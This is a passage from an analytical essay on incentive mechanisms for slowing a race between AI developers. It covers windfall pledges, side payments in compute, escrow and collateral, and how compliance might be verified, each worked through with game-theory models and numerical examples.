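|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.578 | 0.672 | 0.800 |
| 0.4 | 0.578 | 0.575 | 0.600 |
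| 0.5 | 0.578 | 0.527 | 0.500 |

In the middle row, where donation enmity is 0.4, developers gain from a full pledge but lose slightly from a half pledge, so negotiators who compromise between a full pledge and none could leave developers worse off than either would. Small pledges also do little for safety. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company with $5 trillion of profit gives away about a tenth of it, and a pledge of that size lowers the chance of disaster only from 23 to 21 percent when *d* is 0.2.

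Bova and colleagues found that developers accept less attractive causes when the race is more dangerous. Their formulas give the following results when the number of competitors increases and *μ* and *e* stay the same.

| Developers | Chance of disaster with no pledge | Expected payoff with no pledge | Highest donation enmity at which all accept a full pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
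| 3 | 32% | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.19 | 0.81 |

With three or more developers, the limit is higher than the enmity of 0.5. The pledge prevents so many disasters that developers would sign even if they would rather let a rival keep the prize than see the money go to those causes. The limit also rises if losing bothers developers more. With two developers and an enmity of 1, it is 0.71.

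O'Keefe said in the interview that he was unsure whether spreading risk between companies was a reason to sign. Investors can diversify on their own, so corporate law suggests that a company should not pay to insure itself against losing. But Bova and colleagues' result doesn't require developers to dislike risk. The developers in their model maximise their average payoff and gain because fewer races end in disaster.

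### Signing after the leader is known

So far, the developers have chosen the clause before knowing who was ahead. Bova and colleagues also consider a late clause, which the developers choose once they know one another's capabilities. Let *s* be the safety level that the leader would choose without a clause. The smallest pledge that makes the race fully safe is

*τ* = (1 − *s*)/(1 − *ds*),

and the leader gains from it if *d* is at most 1/(1 + *s*). Take the leader that is 0.3 ahead and would choose a safety level of 0.6. The limit is 0.625. At a donation enmity of 0.4, it needs to pledge 53 percent of the prize. Its payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.79, and the follower's rises from 0.30 to 0.55.

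The limit is at least 0.5 for every *s*, higher than the 0.42 for an early clause in the two-developer case. Bova and colleagues conclude that developers would have no reason to leave an early clause mid-race. They write that the leader might want a smaller pledge but would still prefer the original clause to none.

That conclusion doesn't hold for the full pledge that an early clause needs. At a donation enmity of 0.4, the leader gets 0.6 with the full pledge and *s* without it, so it prefers no clause when its lead exceeds 0.3. With two developers and *μ* = 2, this happens in 72 percent of races. In 56 percent of all races, the leader is at least 0.5 ahead and would be fully safe anyway, so it loses 40 percent of the prize's value to a pledge that prevents no disaster. Bova and colleagues still include a limit of 0.5 for those races in their averages, although no pledge of any size would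 benefit the leader.

Cancellation before the race matters less for safety than it seems to, because a leader that cancelled the clause whenever that suited it would mostly do so in races that were safe anyway. The danger would come from leads between 0.3 and 0.5, and the overall chance of disaster would be about 3 percent, compared with 23 percent without any clause. Refusing to pay after winning is a more serious problem, because rivals will have relied on the pledge when they chose their precautions.

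### What happens if one developer refuses

Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. They borrow this rule from assurance contracts, in which each person's contribution to a shared project becomes due only if enough others contribute. The rule protects a developer from being the only one to give up the prize. It also answers the objection, which O'Keefe and colleagues take seriously, that investors would move their money to companies that hadn't signed.

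The rule makes joining look attractive because a developer that refuses can't benefit from the others' pledges. If it refuses, no developer adopts the clause. Chander and Tulkens likewise assumed that one departure from a treaty ends all cooperation.

Bova and colleagues' model can be extended to calculate what a developer would get by leaving while the others remained bound, though they don't do this themselves. Suppose all the developers have made a full pledge, *d* is 0.4, and one developer leaves before the race. It keeps the whole prize if it wins, and if it loses, it still benefits from the winner's donation as much as anyone else.

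| Developers | Everyone pledges | The one that leaves, if the others stay bound | Each of the others | Nobody pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

In both cases, a developer profits by leaving if the others stay, so a clause that gives each developer more than a race would is not enough to keep them all in. The acceptable level of donation enmity also falls, from 0.42 to about 0.25 with two developers and from 0.54 to about a third with three.

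With two developers, the threat to cancel is believable because the one left behind gets 0.58 by dropping its pledge and only 0.47 by keeping it. With three, the remaining pair get 0.49 each by keeping their pledges and only 0.46 each by racing. Even if the contract says that one departure cancels everything, those two could sign a new one, and a developer that expects this will leave. Barrett raises the same objection to the threat to dissolve a treaty, and it applies here whenever there are more than two parties.

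Choosing causes that the developers like could solve the problem. If they like the causes enough for *d* to be 0.2, each gets 0.80 under a full clause. A developer that leaves while the others stay bound gets only 0.77 in a race of two and 0.74 in a race of three. It stays because cutting corners to win would risk a donation it values almost as much as profit. The all-or-nothing rule still helps get two developers to sign, since one that pledges alone gets 0.57, slightly less than it would get if neither pledged.

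The rule also gives every competitor a veto. In the model, each developer becomes more willing to sign as the number of developers grows, but the model assumes that all developers are identical. A real company that has a large lead or doubts the danger could refuse to sign and cancel the clause for everyone. So could a Chinese lab, or a start-up founded after the others signed. A pact could require signatures only from the leading developers, but its members would then risk an outsider winning the whole prize.

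### Giving the money away or paying rivals

A dollar given to charity and a dollar shared among rivals reduce the gain from leaving the pact by the same amount. The earlier example had three labs and a prize worth 90, and a lab that left won 90 percent of the time. Suppose a rule covers half the prize and still binds a lab after it leaves.

| Rule for half the prize | What a lab expects if it stays | What it expects if it leaves | Gain from leaving |
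|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 30 | 81 | 51 |
| The winner gives it to charity | 15 | 40.5 | 25.5 |
| The three labs share it equally | 30 | 55.5 | 25.5 |

Sharing profits with each other costs the labs nothing on average, whereas the charitable pledge halves what each can expect to gain, unless the labs value what the charity does with the money. A lab that expects to gain less also has less to lose in a catastrophe, which makes it somewhat more willing to take risks.

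In Gan's model, competition for the prize adds 0.075 to the threshold that a month of delay must meet. Pledging half the prize to outside causes lowers that amount to 0.05 if the labs place no value on those causes. Sharing half the prize equally instead lowers it to 0.0375.

Sharing the whole prize and giving it all away have the same effect on speed, because winning brings no extra money either way. Each lab gets about 0.77*B* if they give the prize away, which is half of what it gets if they share it but still more than the 0.48*B* it gets from racing. Three identical labs would therefore do better to give the entire prize to causes they care nothing about than to race for it, provided all three were bound to do so.

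Real labs are not identical, and a charitable pledge doesn't compensate any member for staying in the pact. In the example with labs A, B and C, a payment of 12 from the other two was enough to keep A in. Donations can't raise A's income, and a pledge that covers every member lowers it. A pledge can keep A in only if it reduces what A would get outside the pact by more than it reduces what A gets inside. Pledges therefore work best when the members are similar and the main temptation to leave is the prospect of winning. They don't help a member that needs to recover the cost of slowing down.

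Developers might still prefer charity if they dislike enriching their rivals. If the winner of the two-developer race instead pays the loser until both are equally well off, neither has a reason to cut corners, and each gets 0.75. A full pledge to charity gives each 1 − *d*, which is more if *d* is below 0.25. With *n* developers, charity is better if *d* is below *e*(*n* − 1)/*n*. A developer that fears what a rival would do with victory might fall into this range, since it could reasonably prefer funding medical research to giving a competitor the money for its next model.

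Pledging windfall profits to charity also has an advantage over sharing them with the losers when newcomers can enter the race. Paying the losers attracts companies that enter only to collect a share, and each additional entrant leaves less for the rest. Giving the money to charity removes that incentive.

But a pledge works this way only if the same causes get the money whoever wins. Bova and colleagues use a single donation enmity for winner and losers, which implies a common fund. OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's fund each depend on one company's success. A developer that believes its own foundation would spend the money best still has a strong reason to win, even if it will give everything away. Suppose a developer's donation enmity is 0.1 towards its own causes and 0.4 towards its rival's. A full pledge is then worth 0.9 to the winner and 0.6 to the loser, so effective enmity falls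 only to a third, and the chance of disaster is 16 percent instead of zero.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting companies influence how the windfall is spent, to make them more willing to sign. Members of a pact would have to agree before the race how to divide that influence, and the division could not depend on who wins. Otherwise, control of the fund would be another reason to try to win.

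## Paying with computing power, model access or research findings

Members of a pact can also pay each other with computing power, access to a model or research findings. Computing power suits side payments because the receiver uses it month by month. If a developer leaves the pact, the giver can switch off the chips, whereas the developer could keep any cash it received at signing.

The same chips can also be worth more to one developer than to another. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had trouble linking its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites because of delays and mismatched chips, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic, which badly needed capacity, rented the whole site in May 2026. It had planned for tenfold growth but was growing at a rate of 80-fold a year, according to *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (Axios, 2026).

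Chips can keep a lab in the pact when cash can't, if that lab values them more than the labs providing them do. In the earlier example, lab A needed another 25 to stay once its payoff from leaving rose to 55, but B and C could spare only 22. If chips are worth a quarter more to A than to B and C, the two labs can give A its 25 by handing over chips they value at 20. This works only if A would lose the chips by leaving. If A could rent the same capacity on the same terms outside the pact, its payoff from leaving would also rise by 25.

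### How a gift can speed up the receiver

Chips that serve customers or run safety tests can also train a stronger model, so paying a lab in computing power risks speeding up its capability research. Under the looser pact described earlier, each lab puts 7.7 percent of its computing power into capability research and arrives in month 30. If one lab received a gift equal to a tenth of its computing power and put all of it into that research, it would arrive in month 24, according to Gan's formula.

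Restricting the gift to customer service doesn't solve the problem, because the lab can move an equal number of its own chips from customers to research. The pact has to limit all the computing power the lab uses for research. Even then, a limit set as a percentage lets research grow with the gift. At 7.7 percent of the larger total, the lab arrives less than a month early, but if the gift doubled its computing power, the lab would arrive about five months early. A limit set as an amount of computing power, with any increases scheduled in advance, would avoid this.

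### Which resources the giver can control

| Payment | Can the giver restrict its use? | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for safety work only | Yes, if it runs the data centre and inspects the work | Yes |
| Capacity to serve customers | Yes, if it runs only approved products | Yes, but customers may lose service |
| Access to a stronger model | Partly, by monitoring and blocking requests | It can end access, but the receiver keeps what it has learned |
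| Safety methods | Hardly at all | No, but it can withhold later ones |

Giving a lab chips for safety work frees up relatively little of its own computing power for other research. A lab in Gan's model spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety, so it could divert at most that much if the donated chips covered all of its safety work. Under the looser pact, diverting that much would still bring the lab's arrival forward by three or four months. The giver would also have to decide what counts as safety work, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

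Computing power for serving customers gives the giver more leverage over the receiver, which would lose revenue as soon as it lost the chips. It also frees more of the receiver's own chips, since customers use 87 percent of each lab's computing power under the looser pact. But the giver must check who the customers are, because a lab's own AI agents can use the same capacity to write code and run experiments. A rule that counted only the training of new models would therefore miss much of the research.

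Access to a stronger model is harder to contain. The receiver can ask the model for help with research or train its own model on the answers. A giver that keeps the model on its own servers can stop further requests, but if it hands over the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it loses control of them. The offer also loses its value once the receiver has an equally strong model of its own.

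Safety methods are worth sharing but make a poor reward for restraint. They are easy to copy, and a developer has little reason to withhold them from a rival, because a catastrophe at the rival would harm it too. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that by mid-September 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already been working together on safety for several weeks.

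Better safety methods can also encourage racing. In Gan's calculation, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept to their old speed. But the labs raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent.

Of the four, capacity to serve customers looks most useful for holding a pact together, provided the pact also caps the receiver's research.

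### Computing power that rivals already sell each other

The agreement between SpaceX and Anthropic has grown beyond Colossus 1. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the companies filed with the American securities regulator. As of June, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. By October, it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion in total. It will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December.

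SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, which together provide over half its revenue, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Google also supplies Anthropic.

These are sales, so only the part of the benefit that Anthropic could not buy elsewhere would count as a side payment. The sales may still slow the seller's own AI work. Udinmwen reports that Elon Musk has sidelined some of SpaceX's own AI projects and warned that renting out chips might be more profitable than developing new AI. But the competitor that rents the chips may use them for research, so the industry as a whole would not necessarily slow down.

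Musk publicly attached a condition, writing that SpaceX could reclaim the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The press release did not include this condition, according to Fortune (2026). The software developer Simon Willison presumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm. Musk also gave a commercial reason for taking the chips back, saying SpaceX might need them if computing power became "super tight", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal*.

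The terms that Cape Fear Advisors quotes from the filings cover price, capacity and notice, but don't limit the pace of research. However, either SpaceX or Anthropic can cancel on 90 days' notice after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027. SpaceX could therefore threaten to cancel if Anthropic raced, without adding a clause to the contract. It could probably afford to cancel, since it told the regulator that other customers would easily take the capacity. Anthropic could also threaten to stop paying if xAI raced, but that threat is weaker because SpaceX expects to replace it easily.

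If the capacity is worth twice what Anthropic pays for it, losing it for the whole term would cost Anthropic about $120 billion. In Gan's model, a lab in an industry worth $6 trillion gains about $70 billion by leaving the looser pact if the others don't react, and at least $1.09 trillion by leaving the strict one. On these assumptions, the threat of losing the supply deal could keep Anthropic in the looser pact but would barely affect its decision about the strict one.

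SpaceX would be a poor judge of Anthropic's conduct. It could accuse Anthropic, a competitor, to slow it down, or overlook a violation to keep receiving $3.1 billion a month. An outside evaluator with the power to end supply sooner than the current 90 days would be a better choice. Even an immediate cut-off might not stop the research, because a developer that lost a third of its chips could move others from serving customers to research, and would lose business before its research slowed.

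### A matchmaker that taxes cooperation

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a matchmaker, an organisation that would help labs pool computing power, data and research results. Joining would be voluntary. The matchmaker would charge a Pigouvian tax on each deal, which is a fee equal to the harm the deal does to others. It would spend the money on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

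The proposal builds on Tan's race, in which a lab deploys AGI once the asset it would gain is valuable enough. If two labs' assets are worth *V*₁ and *V*₂, pooling adds (*k* − 1)(*V*₁ + *V*₂), which they split equally. The multiplier *k* measures how well their resources complement each other. But more valuable assets reach the deployment trigger sooner, which leaves less time for safety research. Kapelko therefore sets

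fee = *λe*^(−*λτ*) × *D* × 2(*k* − 1)/*μ*.

*D* is the loss from a catastrophe, *τ* is the time spent on safety research before deployment, *λ* is the rate at which that research makes a system safe, and *μ* is the yearly growth in the value of the labs' assets. The first factor is the safety lost for each year of research the labs miss. The last factor is how much sooner the labs deploy because of the deal, summed over both labs.

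Suppose *D* is 100, five years of research give a 50 percent chance of safety, and the assets grow by 20 percent a year. Two labs with assets of 100 each and a *k* of 1.1 gain 20 by pooling. Each deploys half a year earlier, and the fee is 6.9. After paying it, each lab is 6.5 better off.

The labs use the matchmaker if the fee is less than they gain by pooling and less than it would cost to arrange the deal themselves. Kapelko expects large labs to meet both conditions easily but never estimates *k*. For the first condition, its size turns out not to matter, because a larger *k* raises the gain and the fee in the same proportion. Putting the fee into the condition leaves

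*V*₁ + *V*₂ > 2*λe*^(−*λτ*)*D*/*μ*.

In the example, the two assets must be worth more than 69 together. In the earlier example of Tan's race, which has the same *D* and chance of safety, the labs deploy as soon as each asset is worth 20, or 40 together. Before then, they would refuse to pay a fee that covered the harm. They would wait until the assets reached 69 only if the winner had to give the loser more than a fifth of the asset, so the matchmaker might need a prize-sharing rule to attract any customers.

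The second condition is doubtful for computing power. Kapelko argues that direct deals are unprofitable because labs must find complementary resources, agree on who owns the results and check that each side complies. But the formal assumption is only that these costs exceed some fraction of the gain, so a deal could still be profitable. SpaceX and Anthropic arranged a deal worth up to $120.5 billion without a matchmaker. Research results are harder to trade because a lab can't show a rival a discovery without giving it away, so a trusted intermediary could help more there.

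Once the matchmaker has introduced two labs, they might make their next deal directly to save the fee. It would then ban them from future deals. In Kapelko's repeated game, the ban deters them if

fee/2 < *m* × [(*k* − 1)*V* − fee/2] × *γ*/(1 − *γ*),

where *m* is the number of deals a year, *V* is the labs' average asset value, and *γ* is the weight a lab gives to next year's gains relative to this year's. With one deal a year in the example, a lab saves 3.5 once and loses 6.5 in every later year. The condition holds if *γ* is above 0.35, which is a very low bar.

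But the condition assumes that a banned lab loses all its future gains from cooperation. Two labs that already know each other could keep dealing directly and lose only their deals with other labs. In an industry of three, there is only one other lab, and it may be willing to ignore the ban too. A lab that expects to win the race soon also has little reason to care about later deals.

Kapelko's last requirement is that the research money must not advance capabilities much. Let *ρ* be the fraction of its effect that leaks into capability progress. The fund can make deployment safe in time only if

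*ρ* < *τΓα*/(*τΓα* + *Lκ*).

*α* measures how much safety a dollar buys, and *κ* how much speed a leaked dollar adds. *Γ* measures how far the leading lab is from deployment, and *L* how much safety research remains. If *τΓα* equals *Lκ*, the limit is one half. Above the limit, more deals cannot help. Kapelko would fund only projects whose results correlate weakly with general performance on AI benchmarks, but accepts that some leakage is unavoidable.

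The calculation counts the assets' ordinary growth and the leakage from research, but not the jump in value from pooling assets in each deal, which also brings deployment closer. In the example, one deal a year would raise growth from 20 to nearly 30 percent. As the number of deals rises, the time until deployment eventually falls in proportion, while the time needed to make deployment safe falls only with the square root of that number. Too many deals would therefore make the race more dangerous even if none of the research money leaked, so charging a fee equal to the harm may not undo it.

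The matchmaker also does not require anyone to slow down. A safety pact could adapt the idea by admitting only labs that respect a limit on research, so that a lab that left would lose the gains from pooling. The size of *k* would then determine how much a lab had to lose by leaving.

### Publishing every capability finding

Gan examines a more radical exchange, in which three labs publish all their capability findings immediately. The labs then advance at the same pace and finish at the same time. A lab that does more research speeds up its rivals as much as itself, so it can't improve its one-third chance of winning the prize. It also raises the danger at every lab, including its own, and now takes the danger to the others into account, so what is best for one lab is best for all three.

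The labs settle on an average research share of 0.06 percent, the same as under a common rule, although nobody limits their speed. If the contest for the prize ended but the labs didn't share findings, the average would be 0.33 percent. Gan assumes that the shared frontier advances with the average of the labs' efforts. If their findings complemented each other, as Kapelko assumes, each lab could do less research without slowing the frontier's advance.

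Publication in practice has several shortcomings, including delays that give the publishing lab a head start. Under Gan's formula, a six-month lead raises a lab's chance of winning from 33 to 44 percent. American frontier labs are rarely that far apart, so a six-month delay would preserve most of the current competition between them.

A lab could also keep some of its research private and still use everything its rivals published. This would tempt it in much the same way that leaving the strict pact tempts a lab that expects no reaction. Open publication therefore needs enforcement as much as a speed limit does.

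Foreign rivals can also read whatever the labs publish, a problem that Gan's model leaves out. American labs that want to use their lead over China to slow down would give that lead away by publishing their findings. They could share findings only with one another, which would also give each member something to lose by leaving, but several companies would then have to keep the same secrets.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

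In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI offered to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

The promise to stop competing would slow development, but the promise to assist would speed it up. In Gan's model, if one of three labs stops competing, the other two cut back on research and arrive in month 28 instead of month 18. If the lab that stopped also gave its computing power to one of them, doubling what it had, that lab would, with the same research share, arrive in month 23, which undoes about half of the delay. Helping only with safety would avoid most of this speedup, but the Charter does not require that limit.

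The promise also gives projects a reason to hurry, because it rewards them for getting close to AGI. Only the requirement that the project be safety-conscious favours restraint, and the Charter names nobody except OpenAI to judge whether a project meets it. A company that believes it is safer than its rivals, as Tan suggests several leaders do, may never find a rival that qualifies.

OpenAI has since moved away from the idea. In April, Altman (2026) published *Our principles*, which does not repeat the promise, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI proposes shared safety standards but also argues that "competition drives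 progress".

OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in August 2026, so it may not have formally withdrawn the promise. But the Charter left the details to "case-by-case agreements", and without one a rival would have little basis for demanding help.

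## Whether a promised payment would be made

A side payment and the restraint it buys rarely happen at the same time, so one side must act first. Suppose a year of restraint costs lab A 12, and labs B and C promise it 15. If they pay on the first day, A gets 15 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If they pay on the last day, A has already borne the cost, and B and C are 15 better off if they keep the money. In both cases, the side that acts second gains by cheating, and the side that acts first can predict this.

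Instalments reduce the amount at stake. If B and C pay 1.25 at the end of every month in which A holds back, A never risks more than one month's cost, and B and C can never withhold more than 1.25. But this fails if everyone knows which month is the last. B and C have no reason to make the final payment, because no restraint follows it. A therefore races in the last month, which removes the reason to pay for the month before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so the deal fails from the start. Instalments work only if the end date is uncertain and there is always a good chance of another month.

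Equal instalments also suit a safety pact badly, because the sum still to come shrinks with each payment while a lab's gain from leaving probably grows with its computing power. If A is due five yearly payments of 10 and could gain 15 by leaving, it will leave after the fourth. B and C could hold back more of the money until the end, but they would then gain more by defaulting.

### When future dealings are worth more than cheating

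Let *δ* be the weight a lab gives to next month's dealings relative to this month's. It is below one because later money is worth less and because the dealings might end before then. A lab that gains *N* a month from a deal, and loses the deal by cheating, gives up *Nδ* + *Nδ*² + *Nδ*³ and so on, which adds up to *Nδ*/(1 − *δ*). It therefore keeps its promise if

one-time gain from cheating ≤ *N* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

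Suppose a month of restraint is worth 14 to the payer and costs the receiver 8, and the payer hands over 10 at the end of each month. When a payment falls due, the payer can keep the 10 but will then lose its net gain of 4 in every later month. The payer will hand over the money if its discount factor *δ* is at least 10/14, or about 0.71.

The receiver can cheat by racing while it collects the money. If the payer takes *k* months to notice, the receiver saves 8 in each of those months, then loses its net gain of 2 a month. It refrains from racing if 10*δ*ᵏ is at least 8.

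At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, a payment one month away is worth 0.992 of a payment today. Multiplying that by the chance that the race is still on gives *δ*. The race counts as over once one lab has won so decisively that it no longer cares what the others do.

| Chance each month that the race ends | Does the payer pay? | Longest delay in noticing at which the receiver still holds back |
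|---|---|---|
| 1% | Yes | 12 months |
| 5% | Yes | 3 months |
| 20% | Yes | Less than 1 month |
| 30% | No | – |

As the end of the race approaches, the receiver becomes unreliable before the payer does. The table also overstates the receiver's reliability, because it includes only the cost that a cheating lab avoids and not the better chance of winning it gets by racing in secret.

Frequent payments make the payer much less likely to default. The payer in this example defaults only when the chance of the race ending exceeds 28 percent a month. If it paid once a year, it would default when that chance rose above 21 percent a year.

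### A winner that no longer needs its rivals

A share of the prize falls due after the race is over. In the earlier example of equal sharing, the winner of a prize worth 90 owes its two rivals 60. At 10 percent interest, *δ*/(1 − *δ*) is 10 for yearly dealings, so the winner pays willingly only if its future dealings with the losers are worth at least 6 a year to it. A lab with a decisive lead may not want any of the staff, data centres or customers that the losing labs can still offer.

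Spreading the payment over time doesn't help. If the winner owes 6 a year indefinitely, it will keep paying only if those dealings bring in 6.6 a year. Monthly payments for restraint work because each one buys the payer another month of restraint. But a winner owes its rivals a share of the prize only after they have done their part, so paying them buys no further restraint.

This also matters before the race ends. A lab that expects to win soon can agree to generous terms because it doesn't expect to honour them, so the other labs learn very little from its signature. The problem is harder in Tan's race for military and political dominance than with an ordinary commercial lead, where a company that could fall behind again next year still needs its rivals' goodwill and has to obey a court.

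### Putting the money out of reach

Escrow removes the payer's choice about whether to pay. B and C deposit the money with a custodian at the start, and the custodian releases it to A as A complies. B and C can then schedule most of the payment for the end without increasing their temptation to default. If the custodian invests the deposit, the arrangement costs B and C little.

The contract must also specify who gets the money if A breaks the pact. If B and C get it back, they gain by falsely accusing A. Giving it to charity removes that incentive, and B and C still have a reason to report real breaches because they want the racing to stop.

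A forfeitable bond works like the deposit in the first section's example, so it has to exceed what a lab would gain by leaving the pact. By the earlier calculations for an industry worth $6 trillion, that gain is about $70 billion for the looser pact and at least $1.09 trillion for the strict one if the others don't react. Anthropic's $131 billion in hand would have covered the first sum, though the company has promised its suppliers more than that. No lab could deposit the second sum in cash.

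Labs have far more wealth in shares than in cash, and they can transfer shares irrevocably. A winning lab that has only promised to share its profits can default by doing nothing. If its rivals already own part of the company, it has to act to avoid paying them, for example by issuing new shares to dilute theirs or moving the valuable business into another company. The contract can forbid both, and both are hard to hide. Anthropic's charitable commitments include both transfers and promises. The company has already put shares into its public-benefit fund, but its founders can still revoke their personal pledges.

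A lab that receives shares at signing can keep them and still race, as it could with cash. A trustee could instead hold the shares and release a portion each year. The trustee needs to be independent of all the labs and to follow a written rule, because the labs will lobby a trustee that has wide discretion.

### Collateral before deployment

Tan applies the idea of a bond to the last step of the race. A regulator would require the leader to post collateral, *K*, in a separate legal vehicle or with an independent custodian before deploying AGI. In Tan's formula, the leader loses *K* if the system proves unsafe. Without any prize sharing, it deploys once the asset is worth

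(*I* + (1 − *π*)*K*)/*π*,

where *I* is again the cost of deployment and *π* the chance that the system is safe. When *K* is 2*D*, twice what a catastrophe costs each player, this equals the value for which the two together would want to wait. The collateral then stands in for the harm to both.

With the earlier figures (*I* = 10, *D* = 100 and *π* = 0.5), collateral of 100 raises the trigger from 20 to 120, and collateral of 200 raises it to 220.

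Tan describes a stricter contract than the one this formula covers. The leader forfeits the money if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. An uncertified deployment therefore always costs it *K*, so a *K* of 2(1 − *π*)*D* is enough. In the example that is 100, half the amount the formula gives.

Nobody could post even the smaller sum for a global catastrophe. If one cost each player $10 trillion, 2*D* would be $20 trillion, over three times the value assumed above for the whole industry. At even odds of safety, the certificate rule would still require $10 trillion. Tan accepts that nobody could post 2*D* and sees the collateral as most useful against severe but survivable disasters, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. A smaller deposit still delays deployment somewhat. Tan also argues that the same faults in a system could cause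 either kind of disaster, so a deposit sized for the smaller kind discourages both. That is plausible as long as the certificate tests for those faults.

The trigger for payment has to come before the catastrophe. A penalty due afterwards is worthless if nobody survives to collect it, and a company that the catastrophe has already destroyed loses nothing more by owing it. Tan compares the certificate rule to catastrophe bonds for cyberattacks, which pay out based on measurable features of an incident without waiting for a full count of the damage. A safety pact could set the trigger even earlier, when a lab exceeds its research limit.

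Collateral doesn't stop a lab that values winning more than the deposit. Tan writes that forfeiting it could be "a rational price to pay for total strategic dominance" and recommends combining collateral with prize sharing. But the winner could still refuse to share the prize, unless the labs transfer the shares before anyone wins.

### Who decides that a lab has broken its promise

A custodian can't release or withhold money until someone determines whether the lab held back. The White House Accord's auditors check safety controls, not speed, so a payment contract would need its own auditor to certify how much computing power each lab puts into capability research. An auditor that depends on one lab for its fees has a reason to be lenient with that lab, so the members would do better to pay the auditor jointly from the escrow account.

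The speed of detection matters as much as the choice of judge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of a future race can keep two firms at a safe pace without any payment. But when the danger is moderate, the threat works only if each firm sees the other's progress within a certain delay.

Suppose a firm at full speed raises its own profit by 8 percent a month and lowers its rival's by 7 percent. Both firms discount the future by 2 percent a month, and the safety threshold advances at half of full speed. If exceeding the threshold carries a 1 percent monthly chance of disaster, the formula gives a longest workable delay of about 9 months. If the chance is 2 percent, the limit rises to about 27 months, because a firm that cheats faces a greater risk from its own racing.

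A pact can deter cheating even when detection is uncertain. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, complying is worth 2.5 to each, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2, and an advance that the rival catches in time is worth 1.0. A country complies if the chance of its rival catching it in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent. If one country pays the other 0.3 for complying, this threshold falls to 18 percent for the receiver but rises to 45 percent for the payer. Payments can therefore replace some inspection when one party is much more tempted to cheat than the other.

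Agreement is harder for frontier labs because they are close in capability. Gan finds that if a country could win outright by edging ahead of an equal rival, no amount of monitoring would deter it from breaking the agreement, since the rival would have no time to respond. In Gan's main example, an agreement between equals can start only if a country that breaks away would need a lead of at least 6.9 months to win outright.

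The chips themselves might provide faster evidence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers agreements between states whose AI chips carry an extra processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor produces reports of the chip's activity that other states can verify.

To see whether such an agreement would last, they compare keeping it, which is worth 1 to each side, with breaking it first. Winning the race is worth *U*, and both losing and a catastrophe are worth 0. If *q* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and *w* is the first breaker's chance of winning otherwise, the agreement holds when

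*U* × (1 − *q*) × *w* < 1.

With *U* = 1.5 and *q* = 10 percent, it holds as long as *w* is below 74 percent. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection would keep *w* close to 50 percent. Under the contest formula in Gan's model of the labs, one of two rivals needs a 14-month head start to reach 74 percent, so detection within a few months would be enough. But the result is fragile, because if winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the limit falls to 56 percent, which a rival can reach with a head start of only three months.

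Aarne and Petrie expect agreements to be more stable if chips only report activity than if they block forbidden work, because a side that discovers a breach can immediately use its own chips freely. If the chips enforce the rules, a side that has secretly learned to bypass the restrictions can race while its rival's chips are still locked.

Reporting is enough for side payments, because a verified report could trigger each month's payment without anyone judging the lab's conduct. Someone would still have to define which computations count as capability research, and a lab could claim to have lost some chips and run them in secret. The technology also needs work, since older chips lack the processor and Aarne and Petrie doubt that commercial security designs are strong enough for agreements between hostile states. They also propose testing about one in every thousand finished devices in detail,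 which would give a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones.

Tan argues that a lagging developer may rush out an unsafe system if it learns that its rival is about to deploy. Monitoring therefore supports payment in instalments well while deployment is far off, but it may trigger such a rush when deployment is near.

### Promises that the next negotiation can cancel

Members of a pact may also agree among themselves to drop a promise to an outsider. *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts* (Miller and Watson, 2025) examines when a coalition can commit to rewarding outsiders. The paper is a preliminary draft for the American Economic Association's 2026 conference.

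In their model, the same situation recurs indefinitely, everybody observes every action and payment, and no court enforces anything. Only a fixed group of insiders can negotiate, and in each period they get a chance to renegotiate with probability *ρ*. Anyone, including outsiders, can pay anyone else before and after the period's actions.

Miller and Watson prove that an outsider's past actions don't affect its prospects just after a renegotiation. The coalition therefore can't motivate an outsider with rewards or punishments that would come after the next renegotiation.

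In the proof, insiders can compensate one another, so when they renegotiate they choose whatever gives them the largest total. Suppose an outsider that had behaved well was due to receive more than one that had behaved badly. The insiders were prepared to carry out the harsher plan after bad behaviour, so they can also threaten it after good behaviour. They demand that the outsider hand over the difference, and they share the proceeds. Every insider prefers this, so they don't keep the more generous promise.

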